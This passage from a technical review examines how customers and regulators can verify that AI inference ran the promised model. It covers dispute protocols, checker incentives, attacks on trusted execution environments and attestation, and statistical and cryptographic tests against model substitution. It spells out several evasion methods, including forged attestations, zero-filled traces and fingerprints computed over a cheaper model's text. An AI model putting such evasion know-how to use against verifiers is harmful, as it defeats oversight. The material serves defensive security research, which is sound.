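They then attacked their own system. The attacker knows all the tolerances and adds tiny errors throughout the network, trying to force a particular wrong answer without exceeding any tolerance. With the measured tolerances, none of the 1,250 attacks on each of three models succeeded. With the worst-case calculated limit, up to 58.6 per cent succeeded against BERT-large, a text classifier in this test, and up to 12.6 per cent against Qwen3-8B, a language model. The tighter calculated limit reduced the success rate to zero for BERT-large and at most 2.4 per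 cent for Qwen3-8B, but unlike the worst-case limit, it does not strictly guarantee that an honest provider will pass.

None of the 1,000 honest runs of each model exceeded the measured tolerances, but the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

The attacks provide less evidence about cases where the top answers have nearly equal scores. For each input, Yao and colleagues sorted the possible answers into five bands by how close they came to winning, and chose one target at random from each. With Qwen3-8B, even the closest band contains tens of thousands of tokens, so the target was rarely the runner-up. Making the runner-up win would be easier, and GPUs can produce the same result by accident, without an attack. Yao and colleagues suggest committing to a tie-break rule in advance, such as taking the first token in alphabetical order. But two runs could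 still differ on whether the scores were close enough to count as a tie.

Once the search has reached a single operation, the challenger compares the provider's result with the calculated limit, which catches crude cheating such as a swapped model. If the result is within that limit, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the result is also within the measured tolerance. TAO therefore needs an honest majority on the committee in the cases a careful attacker would create, though the committee only has to repeat one operation.

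When nobody disputed the result, TAO made Qwen3-8B 0.3 per cent slower. This figure compares two settings of the same 32-bit software, so it doesn't show what a company would lose by giving up 16-bit numbers. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a normal run. For BERT-large, splitting the network into 12 parts per round instead of two reduced the number of rounds from 11 to about three.

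New GPUs or software may round differently, so the owner has to keep updating the measured tolerances. TAO seems the better choice for a service that uses many kinds of GPU, and Verde for a decision that has to come out the same every time.

### Paying someone to check

Somebody has to rerun the model to find out whether there is anything to dispute, so supporters' claim that repetition takes little work unless there is a dispute is true only for the provider.

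If providers are nearly always honest, a checker who is paid only for catching cheating has no reason to check. Once checkers stop, providers can cheat safely. Conway and colleagues calculate how often a provider cheats at the equilibrium of this "verifier's dilemma". If a check costs C, a successful challenge earns the checker R, and undetected cheating costs the checker L, the provider cheats with probability C/(R + L). With C at 0.1 cents and R + L at one dollar, it cheats on one request in a thousand.

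The provider can test whether checkers actually repeat the computation. It first posts a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each checker then hashes the result with the checker's own address and has to respond if the hash falls below a set threshold. A checker who should respond but doesn't loses a deposit G. If p is the chance of having to respond and C is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile whenever pG > C.

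Conway and colleagues put the cost of this test at $0.002 per request, twice the $0.001 that running the model costs in the same example. The test would also fail for a yes-or-no loan decision, because a checker could skip the computation, hash both answers and see which one matched the provider's hash. To prevent this, the hash would have to cover intermediate results too.

Yao and colleagues propose random audits with heavy fines. If a provider saves 0.8 cents by using a smaller model, and audits catch it 5 per cent of the time, any fine above 16 cents makes cheating unprofitable. This is a strong argument when the provider is cheating to save on computing. But at the same audit rate, someone who stood to gain 20,000 from a false loan approval would still profit on average unless the fine was more than 380,000.

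*Fortytwo* (2025) reports that ORA, a service that uses opML, has processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This is weak evidence, because nobody would notice an attack on a request that nobody reran.

Research on the "game of coding" tries to avoid needing either an honest majority or a referee. Two machines each report a number, and a collector accepts and pays for the reports only if they are close together. Suppose one machine correctly reports 100 and the collector accepts a gap of at most 2. A cheat who reports 110 earns nothing, while one who reports 102 is paid but moves the average of the two reports by only 1. *Game of Coding* (2024) works out the best strategies for both sides, and Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues (2026), in *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations*, extend them to lists of numbers, such as the updates computed during training.

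These results depend on what the cheat wants, which the collector usually doesn't know, as *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) points out. A cheat who wanted the collector to get no answer would report 110 and give up the fee. One cheat could also control many machines, and a second *Game of Coding* paper (2024) looks for rules under which extra machines bring no advantage. None of this suits Bob's loan, because the decision is yes or no and can't be slightly wrong.

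### Showing the checkers Bob's data

Anyone who reruns M needs M and X. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) warns that a dispute can expose the model's intermediate values and the user's prompt. Yao and colleagues intend TAO for models with public weights, or for regulated settings in which authorised checkers may see everything.

Revealing X only after someone disputes the decision wouldn't work, because nobody can tell whether to dispute it without seeing X. As a compromise, Bob's phone could run M and send Y with the commitment c, and PrivaLoan could then choose one applicant in 20 at random to reveal X to an independent auditor. The other 19 would reveal only Y. To offset the expected gain from cheating, the fine would have to be 19 times the loan. Few applicants could pay that, so PrivaLoan would have to rely on the threat of prosecution for fraud.

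Another option is to run the checkers inside TEEs. PrivaLoan would need special chips again, but it could use chips from different manufacturers and require their answers to match. An attacker who broke one chip could then read X but couldn't forge the decision. As with several Town Crier machines, though, each extra TEE is another place from which Bob's data could leak.

### Waiting for the result

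*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* and *Fortytwo* both give seven days as the typical challenge period. Dishonest challengers can prolong the wait by disputing a correct result one after another, though each loses a stake.

Conway and colleagues reply that zero-knowledge proofs also take time, and that a large model's proof might take longer than the challenge period. In their example from early 2024, the proof for a 1-million-parameter model took about 80 minutes. FlashProve now takes minutes for a model 400,000 times as large, so their argument is much weaker than it was.

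Verde avoids this wait because the providers run the job at the same time, and PrivaLoan can accept matching answers immediately. With opML or TAO, PrivaLoan could pay checkers to respond within hours. Even a week may be acceptable for a mortgage, as long as the lender holds the money until the challenge period ends.

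## Whether attestation holds against someone who controls the machine

Running the checkers inside TEEs would protect Bob's data only if the machines' owners can't bypass the TEEs, and those owners often have a reason to try. Bob owns the phone that produces his loan decision, and a company that wants to prove how it trained a model may own the whole data centre. But chipmakers design server TEEs to withstand hostile software, not physical tampering by someone with access to the machine.

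*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that memory encryption protects against passive physical attacks, such as removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere. Intel and AMD exclude active tampering, such as inserting a device between the processor and its memory, from the attacks they cover. The disagreement is over whether a checker should accept an attestation from a machine that the prover could tamper with in this way.

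### Why servers have weaker memory protection

Intel's original SGX, built for PCs, protected memory with an integrity tree, a structure like the Merkle trees in opML. The tree let the processor detect whether someone had altered data or replaced it with an older copy. The encryption also varied with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext.

This protection limited how much memory SGX could cover. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit at 512 megabytes, far too little for a large language model. Intel wanted its servers to protect up to a terabyte.

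To cover that much memory, the newer designs (scalable SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP) use deterministic encryption, so the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data. If a program always stores its loan decision at the same address, an encrypted "yes" looks the same each time until the key changes. Someone who can watch the memory and learns which pattern means "yes" can recognise later approvals. The server designs also lack the integrity tree that protected against old copies.

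### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

Two attacks in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, exploited this weakness in Intel servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. In both, the attacker needed physical access to insert a device on the memory connection. Intel acknowledges in *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks* that the attacks exposed data inside SGX, including the keys that sign attestations.

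In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, which extended the problem to servers with DDR5 memory. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel, which the machine's owner can do.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestations from a fully updated Intel server. They could then sign a quote for any program, whether or not it was running in a TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key, but anyone with a program's signing key can forge that program's signed answers.

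They also got around NVIDIA's confidential mode without breaking the GPU. A forged Intel quote let them present another computer's GPU attestation as their own, so an AI program passed the checks while running with no protection. One of their targets was dstack, Phala's software for running programs in TEEs. Phala is also the company behind several of the benchmarks above.

Intel and AMD have not promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) restates that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel has also indicated that updating the processor's microcode, its built-in low-level software, can't change the memory encryption on current chips.

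Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its memory, but no cloud company then offered the chip in confidential mode for testing. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Blackwell controls access to the memory but stores the weights there unencrypted, because encryption would slow every read. *CloakLM*'s account seems more likely. The memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so it is harder to reach than a server's memory modules. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes that NVIDIA, too, excludes attacks that open the package.

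*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a software-only attack that steals data from a GPU's memory. It uses Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker must be able to run code on the same GPU as the victim. In a test on a desktop or workstation GPU, the attack recovered a private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that the attack can also take over the host computer, and that NVIDIA said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer. The key-theft test shows a risk in sharing GPUs, but it doesn't show that confidential mode fails.

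Software-only attacks, which TEEs are supposed to prevent, can also lead to forged attestations. The 2022 attack ÆPIC Leak exploited an Intel processor that failed to clear old data from an internal register. An attacker who controlled the machine's software could read secrets from SGX programs and forge attestations.

The more recent *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. AMD derives each key from chip secrets and the firmware version, so someone with the seed could presumably make a machine with old, vulnerable firmware look fully updated. Updating the firmware would not make that chip's attestations trustworthy again.

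### Limits that need no attack on the chip

Anyone who accepts an attestation trusts the manufacturer not to certify a fake TEE. If an intelligence agency persuaded or forced a chipmaker to help, it could obtain valid certificates for a machine that protects nothing. Those certificates wouldn't let the agency decrypt a TEE that is already running, but Bob's app could send his statements to the fake one. The manufacturer can also make mistakes. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, Google discovered in 2025 that AMD used a weak hash to check microcode signatures, so an attacker could load malicious microcode.

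Rollback is another problem. A program in a TEE usually saves its state to a disk that belongs to the machine's operator. Encryption stops the operator from reading or editing the saved state, but not from replacing it with an older copy.

Suppose MediModels' program may publish only one statistic about Alice's hospital, with differential-privacy parameter ε = 0.1. If the program records on disk that it has published the statistic, MediModels can restore the disk to its earlier state and run the program again. After ten runs with fresh noise, ε could reach 1, and Alice's record could change the probability of a set of results by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.1. A random challenge doesn't prevent this, because a program restored from an old state can still produce a new quote. The program needs a counter that MediModels can't turn back, for example one on a machine that somebody else runs.

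The third limit is that an attestation may not be tied to the network connection it is used for. In attested TLS, the client checks an attestation as well as the server's certificate, but some products attest only to a key that the server uses to open connections. Someone who steals that key can use the real attestation for a connection of their own.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an endpoint-substitution relay. Bob's app sends his statements to an impostor, who reads them and passes them on to the real service. The service returns the correct decision, so Bob has no reason to suspect anything.

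OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records a flaw of this kind, on both Intel and AMD hardware, in Cocos AI, a system for running AI programs in TEEs. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues analysed seven ways of tying an attestation to the TLS handshake and found that all seven allow relays. They recommend attesting after the handshake. Privasys, one of the affected companies, made that change in September 2026.

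Their unfinished draft argues that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. It notes that the Cocos AI flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, higher than any score it lists for chip flaws. But TEE.fail has no score, probably because the vendors consider it out of scope, so the comparison is misleading.

In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) replies that well-designed versions fail only if a private key leaks, and that, software bugs aside, a leak requires a physical attack. But a leak through a bug would expose Bob's data just as much. Sardar and colleagues also note that a fault in some Zen 5 processors could make them return poor random numbers while reporting success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers.

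Gu and colleagues' own system, TLSLatch, attests to the server's temporary key for the current connection and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. A thief with the server's long-term key can't reuse the attestation for a new connection. Small requests took 57 to 66 per cent less time with TLSLatch than with a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another.

### Proving where the machine is

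The main response to physical attacks is to put the machine in a data centre whose owner has no reason to cheat. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument is sensible for Bob's loan but weaker if a government can order the company to cooperate. It also rests on incentives, not on any test of data-centre security.

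An ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is. Someone could extract the key from a server at home and use it to sign quotes for a program that they claim runs in the cloud. The checker therefore needs evidence of who has physical control of the machine.

Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, does this with the unique number in each processor.

1. The data centre's owner reads the number from evidence signed by the chipmaker.
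2. The owner signs a certificate for that number.
3. The checker verifies the quote as usual and confirms that its number matches the certificate.

A key stolen from a server at home doesn't help the thief, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that server's number. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

Rezabek and colleagues' system, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds a second attestation from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip or a software version of one that records how a machine started up. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and DCEA checks that the TPM and the TEE are on the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues proved that DCEA works even if the host's software is malicious.

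| System | Who vouches for the machine | TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a TPM | TDX in the prototype |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation with its own machines | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA (emulated) |

Sakurai objects that DCEA is slower, taking 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM quote, and that TPMs have had security flaws. Someone could also tamper with the connection to a separate TPM chip, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) describes a way to reduce that risk. But DCEA's stricter form checks more than TEE Anchor does, because it also verifies the software that manages the virtual machines. Rezabek and colleagues note that recent attacks have used that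 software to extract secrets without physical access.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Members may confirm a machine's location by seeing it in person or by attaching a tamper-evident radio tag, and adding a machine to the register takes a majority vote. This costs more than a certificate from the owner, but nobody has to take the owner's word for where the machine is.

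All these systems assume that attackers can't access the listed machines. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes insiders with physical access and hardware compromised before delivery. If someone used a software attack like the one on EPYC Milan to extract a listed chip's secrets remotely, the location certificate would make the forged attestations more convincing.

### Using different chips and cancelling stolen keys

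Requiring an Intel machine and an AMD machine to agree protects against a flaw like ÆPIC Leak that affects one company's chips, and against one dishonest manufacturer. It is much less useful against someone who owns both machines, because TEE.fail worked on both brands by exploiting the same kind of encryption. The two machines should at least have different owners.

The chipmaker can revoke a leaked key once somebody discovers the leak. Keysight (2025) points out that each SGX machine has its own key, so one leak compromises only one machine's identity. But the checker can't tell a quote signed by a thief from a real one, so a careful thief could use the key for a long time.

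With TEE Anchor, the data centre's owner can then revoke a machine's certificate quickly, without waiting for the chipmaker. Checking the list of revoked certificates adds less than a millisecond. Old attestations are harder to deal with. If Bob shows an ombudsman a quote from last year and the key has since leaked, the ombudsman needs separate evidence that the quote existed before the leak, such as an entry in a public log.

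### A cloud service, a borrower's phone and a developer's data centre

Attestation works best for a customer checking a cloud service. Suppose Bob sends his statements to PrivaLoan's model on a large cloud company's servers. PrivaLoan may want to misuse them, but it has no physical access to the machines, and the cloud company has little interest in his loan. Bob's app should check the program, its location and the connection. If PrivaLoan moved the model to its own building, the location check would lose most of its benefit, even if every signature was still valid.

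When PrivaLoan checks a decision made on Bob's phone, Bob owns the hardware and has a reason to cheat. TEE.fail attacked servers, so it is little evidence of how hard a phone would be to break. But even if attacking a phone cost ten times as much as TEE.fail, a loan of 20,000 would more than cover it. PrivaLoan could limit its losses by allowing each chip only one loan. It can't rely on customers' devices having better memory encryption, because Intel has discontinued the consumer version of SGX that had it.

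The app around the TEE is also a risk for PrivaLoan. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRA-TLS* that a dishonest app can give false inputs to a genuine program in a TEE and still get a valid attestation. Their system adds a check on the app, but it assumes that nobody can alter the operating system's kernel after startup, which is a strong assumption for a phone the borrower controls. Tying the decision to the commitment c solves the input problem more directly, and if M is small, a zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the phone.

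The hardest case is a government checking an AI developer's own data centre. The developer controls the building, the machines and the staff, and can afford far better equipment than Chuang and colleagues used. No neutral cloud company is involved. If the developer signs the location certificates itself, the certificates prove only that it claims the machines as its own.

The government would need some physical control, such as inspectors who register the chips, seals on the servers and unannounced visits. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's witnesses and tags are a small-scale version of this. A foreign government would also have to trust the chipmaker, which might be in the same country as the developer and subject to the same authorities. It could rely less on the physical controls and the chipmaker by repeating a random sample of the recorded work on its own machines, if the developer agreed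 to hand over the weights and data for that sample.

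## Whether a customer can tell which model answered

Most customers of AI services have no inspectors, and many get no attestation either. They send a prompt and get text back. Suppose PrivaLoan makes loan decisions with a large language model that another company hosts. The host can save money by running a smaller model, compressing the weights, or letting the model reason for fewer tokens. It can also add hidden instructions to the start of every prompt.

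The text alone rarely shows which model answered. The dispute is over how much PrivaLoan can learn by testing the service from outside and how much requires evidence that only the host can supply.

Even the host may not know that something is wrong. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. *DiFR* also reports that some companies serving the Kimi K2 model scored only 61 to 72 per cent for similarity to a reference version, based on how the model called tools.

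### What a model's identity includes

Juels and Koushanfar's specification covers the execution environment as well as the weights, and a commercial language model has a large environment. Song's proof system, FlashProve-Next, commits the host to:

- the weights exactly as deployed, and their number format
- the tokenizer, and the templates and hidden prompts around the customer's text
- the rule for picking each token, including the secret key behind its random numbers
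- the rules for tool calls, structured output and stopping.

Changing any of these could alter PrivaLoan's decisions. For example, a hidden instruction to refuse doubtful cases would lead PrivaLoan to reject more borrowers without any change to the model's weights.

Model consistency, which is all that VET's web proofs give, fixes nothing on this list.

### Judging by the text

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect a substituted model without access to the provider's systems. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four open models from versions compressed to 8 bits per weight. Accuracy stayed between about 49 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. The same kind of classifier reaches about 98 per cent when telling unrelated models apart and 80 per cent when telling apart larger and smaller models from one series.

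Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. The models usually named their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or compression less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction can also make a model give a false name.

Benchmark scores are too noisy to show whether a host has compressed a model. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 29.6 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and its compressed 8-bit version scored 33.2 per cent. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

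Cai and colleagues also examined the model equality test, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin designed. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions where pairs of replies have the same token. If both run the same model, replies from different sources should match as often as replies from one source. Suppose pairs from the same source match at 10 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 8. The test statistic is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4, whereas identical models would give about 0. To judge whether 4 is large, the customer shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

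For smaller models, this test detected 8-bit compressed versions less than 20 per cent of the time, even when every reply came from the compressed version. It did better on larger models, but when the host used the compressed version for only 20 per cent of replies, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the test's false-alarm rate.

Some services also return the probability the model gave each token, which reveals much more about the weights. But four of the eleven services in Cai and colleagues' comparison from March 2025 returned no probabilities, and any host can stop returning them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined host and that TEEs were the most robust option.

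### A better text test

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer test that extracts more information from the text. The test assumes that the customer has a copy of the advertised model, which she uses to measure how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.

At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability. If the token that appears has probability q, its surprisal is −log q. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprisal to expect, H, and the variance, σ². The score of a whole reply is

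z = Σ(−log qₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. The surprisal, in bits, is 1 for the first token and 2 for either of the others. Its average is 1.5 and its variance is 0.25 at each position, so the denominator is √(100 × 0.25) = 5. A reply that uses a less likely token at 50 positions scores 0, and one that does so at 65 positions scores (35 × 1 + 65 × 2 − 150)/5 = 3.

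Honest hosts use different default prompts and temperatures (the temperature is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common). These choices shift the scores of all the replies together, whereas a substitute model affects only the replies it writes. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are too many. The limit was between five and eight out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

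The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent across 26 honest services. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, caught a host that replaced 10 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's replies.

| Substitute model | Caught with short replies | Caught with long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
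| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took at most about eight minutes on one GPU, so PrivaLoan could easily run one every week.

The zero in the table is a serious gap. Even when a quarter of the replies came from that earlier release, the test caught it at most 7 per cent of the time. Mei and colleagues count 4-bit weights as an honest setting, so the test isn't built to catch compression either. In 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones, it flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. Whether those flags are false alarms depends on what the customer thinks she is buying.

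Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated the dishonest hosts by mixing replies from two models. They report that the model equality test caught none of the 10 per cent substitutions with short replies once it had to allow for the same honest settings, but they had adapted that test for the comparison. The tests did not include any attempts to evade *API-TAIL*.

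An AI agent's choice of tools may reveal more about which model answered than its wording does. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a service picks each tool in fixed situations with how often a trusted reference does, and reports telling apart all 630 pairs of model versions it tested.

All the statistical tests need a trusted copy of the model or samples from one. PrivaLoan can get either for an open model, but usually not for a model whose weights only the developer holds.

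### Fingerprints from inside the model

With each reply, a cooperative host can send a fingerprint, which is a small record of the numbers inside the model as it ran. The checker runs the finished text through her own copy of the model and compares the numbers. This takes less work than writing the reply, because a model typically reads text three to five times as fast as it writes.

*TOPLOC* (2025) records the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer once every 32 tokens and encodes them as a polynomial. Song reports that each encoding takes 258 bytes. Storing all of the layer's values for those 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as compressed weights.

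With *SVIP* (2024), the host returns values from the model's hidden layers, and the customer uses them as input for a test task. The designers train the task to work well only with values from the right model, so they need that model's weights and must train a new task for each model. According to Song, SVIP misses fewer than 5 per cent of substitutes and wrongly flags fewer than 3 per cent of honest replies. At a 3 per cent rate, 1,000 honest replies would produce about 30 false alarms, so a single alarm is weak evidence that the host substituted another model.

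Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden values by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. This reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between sets of values. It identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and it needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints to perform as well.

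These fingerprints show that somebody ran the right model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. A host could have a cheap model write the reply, then run the right model over it to make the fingerprint. If reading is three to five times as efficient as writing, this second step would cost only a fifth to a third as much as having the right model write the reply. The host would then save money if the other model were cheap enough, although Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing because the host still has to run the right model.

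### Checking the tokens against a shared seed

Their other method, Token-DiFR, prevents this trick and needs no fingerprint. The host and the checker agree on a random seed, which determines a small amount of noise for each possible token. The host adds this noise to the model's scores and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the model scores "approve" at 2.0 and "refuse" at 1.8, and the seed adds 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so the next token should be "refuse". If the reply says "approve", the checker records a gap of 0.2. Rounding differences between GPUs can also cause a gap when two totals are almost equal, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens.

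More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Token-DiFR identified 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a host that compressed only the KV cache (the model's stored values for earlier tokens) to 8 bits.

A simpler method measures only the average surprisal of the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting a compressed model's temperature until its average matched the original model's. The simpler method then did little better than chance at detecting the compressed model, while Token-DiFR still worked.

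Token-DiFR is less reliable when honest hosts differ a lot. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on two types of GPU, the standard Token-DiFR score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. One widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest group in their main analysis. These error rates don't mean much until someone decides which differences are acceptable.

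The checker also needs the weights, the full prompt and, unless the host turns randomness off, the seed. Customers can already use the method on hosts of open models by asking for replies without randomness. Checking for identical replies fails there (Cai and colleagues found no exact matches across 100 prompts), but Token-DiFR measures how far the host's choices were from the checker's. For a closed model, the developer would have to give an auditor the weights and any hidden prompts.

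### Following a random path

A host could give customers who don't have the weights some evidence of which model answered by committing to every intermediate value of a run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a statistical proof that does this. The host puts the values, called the trace, in a Merkle tree. The checker picks an output, and the host opens the values and weights used to compute it so that she can redo the calculation. She then picks one of those values at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until she reaches the input.

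This check catches a substituted model because that model's internal values differ from the right model's nearly everywhere. Recomputing almost any path with the committed weights would therefore reveal a mismatch.

An invented trace can have far fewer errors. Suppose each layer has 4,096 values and the host wants to change the decision on one borrower. It runs the right model, alters one value in a middle layer enough to flip the result, and calculates everything after that correctly. Only one step in the trace is wrong, and a random path has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. So the method is useful against a host that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but not against one with a reason to falsify a particular answer.

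Checking larger pieces doesn't remove the problem if the sample is small. Song describes SLP, a system that proves 5 of the 163 blocks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 1,259 seconds. It picks only three of those blocks at random, so it would catch a single altered block about 2 per cent of the time.

### Why many proofs cover an integer stand-in

Full zero-knowledge proofs cover every step of the computation, but usually for an integer version of the model, because reproducing every floating-point rounding inside a proof would take a lot of extra work.

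The proof therefore identifies a model that may not have produced the answer. Sable's integer model and the original agree on the next token 86.3 per cent of the time. If that rate held independently at each position, the two would produce the same ten-token answer only 23 per cent of the time.

A company that keeps serving the floating-point version will therefore sometimes give an honest answer that it can't prove.

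Song argues that those failures also leak information, because they depend on hidden numbers inside the model. If the host fails to prove one reply in every 2²⁰ (about a million), a customer who sends that many requests has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. An attacker could choose prompts to make failures more likely and learn something about the weights.

### FlashProve-Next: random checks within rounding limits

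Song's solution is to prove samples of the floating-point computation itself.

1. The host publishes one commitment to the model's full identity, with a proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. While the model runs, the host records the inputs and outputs of its operations, and then commits to the record.
3. A hash of that commitment and the visible reply picks operations and tokens at random.
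4. The host proves in zero knowledge that each chosen output follows from its recorded input and the committed weights, to within a rounding limit. For each chosen token, it proves that the committed rule for picking tokens allowed it.

Each check starts from the recorded input, so rounding errors don't build up across layers. Storing a number in bf16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to one part in 256, so a correct result of 100 might appear as a value from about 99.6 to 100.4. When Song compressed the weights to 4 bits, the largest errors in the affected operations were typically hundreds or thousands of times the limit. TAO also gives each operation a tolerance, but its checkers have to see the weights and the data.

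By default, the proof takes 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover the work on the input, the work on the reply, and the choice of tokens. If half the work in one pool is bad, each sample from that pool misses it with probability 1/2, so all 105 miss with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The host can get a new set of samples by changing a random number in its commitment. But even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is at most

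2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in 2 trillion.

The formal guarantee applies only when a host skips at least half of the work in a pool. Song says that at the default settings, a host may skip just under half on every reply and still be accepted. Sampling gives more protection than that near the limit, since a host that skipped 49 per cent would need about 2¹⁰² attempts to pass. But if it skipped 10 per cent, all 105 samples would miss the skipped work about once in 64,000 attempts, and a computer can make that many quickly. Extending the guarantee down to 10 per cent would take 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving.

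### Inventing a trace full of zeros

FlashProve-Next must also handle fabricated traces. In one of Song's tests, the cheating host skipped every other layer and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped operations. Any weights multiplied by zero give zero, so nearly all the checks passed. The host avoided 38 per cent of the computation, but only 0.011 per cent of the work counted as bad.

Song's remedy is to also check the steps that produced each sampled input, going back three stages. The paper gives two figures for the share of work that then counts as bad, 98.7 per cent in a table and 38 per cent in the text. The difference matters because 38 per cent is below the default limit of 50 per cent.

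A related trick still works, in which a host replaces the earlier text's values with zeros from an early layer onwards. Song estimates that this could save about 70 per cent of the work of reading a prompt, with only about 4 per cent counted as bad. Song considers the trick too exotic to defend against and hasn't measured its effect on the answers. I'm less relaxed about it, because saving that much work would give a host a good reason to write the software.

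### What Song has measured

The main tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. On a consumer graphics card, generating a reply took 3.84 seconds and producing a proof with all 315 samples took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long. Checking the proof took 12 seconds. This run fell short of Song's specification because it made 150 queries to the underlying commitment scheme instead of 168 and traced inputs back one stage instead of three.

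Another mode uses fewer samples. The customer saves the host's commitment, then releases an unpredictable number that determines which samples are checked, so the host can't keep retrying in private. If half the work in some pool is bad, the chance of accepting the reply with 153 samples is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, even after 2³⁰ attempts. On a larger GPU with newer software, this mode took 570 seconds, including 450 for proving. That is still about 100 times as long as generating the reply. Song also hasn't finished the argument that the newer software keeps the weights secret.

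FlashProve proves every step of a much larger model using roughly 70 times the computation, so it isn't yet clear that sampling reduces computation. However, the two ratios have different baselines, and Song's system, unlike FlashProve, supports hidden prompts and ordinary floating-point software.

Results for larger models are partial. Song proved a reply from a 4-billion-parameter model with six samples, far too few for the guarantee. The test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, revealed some of the weights, and didn't connect the recorded values to the reply the customer received.

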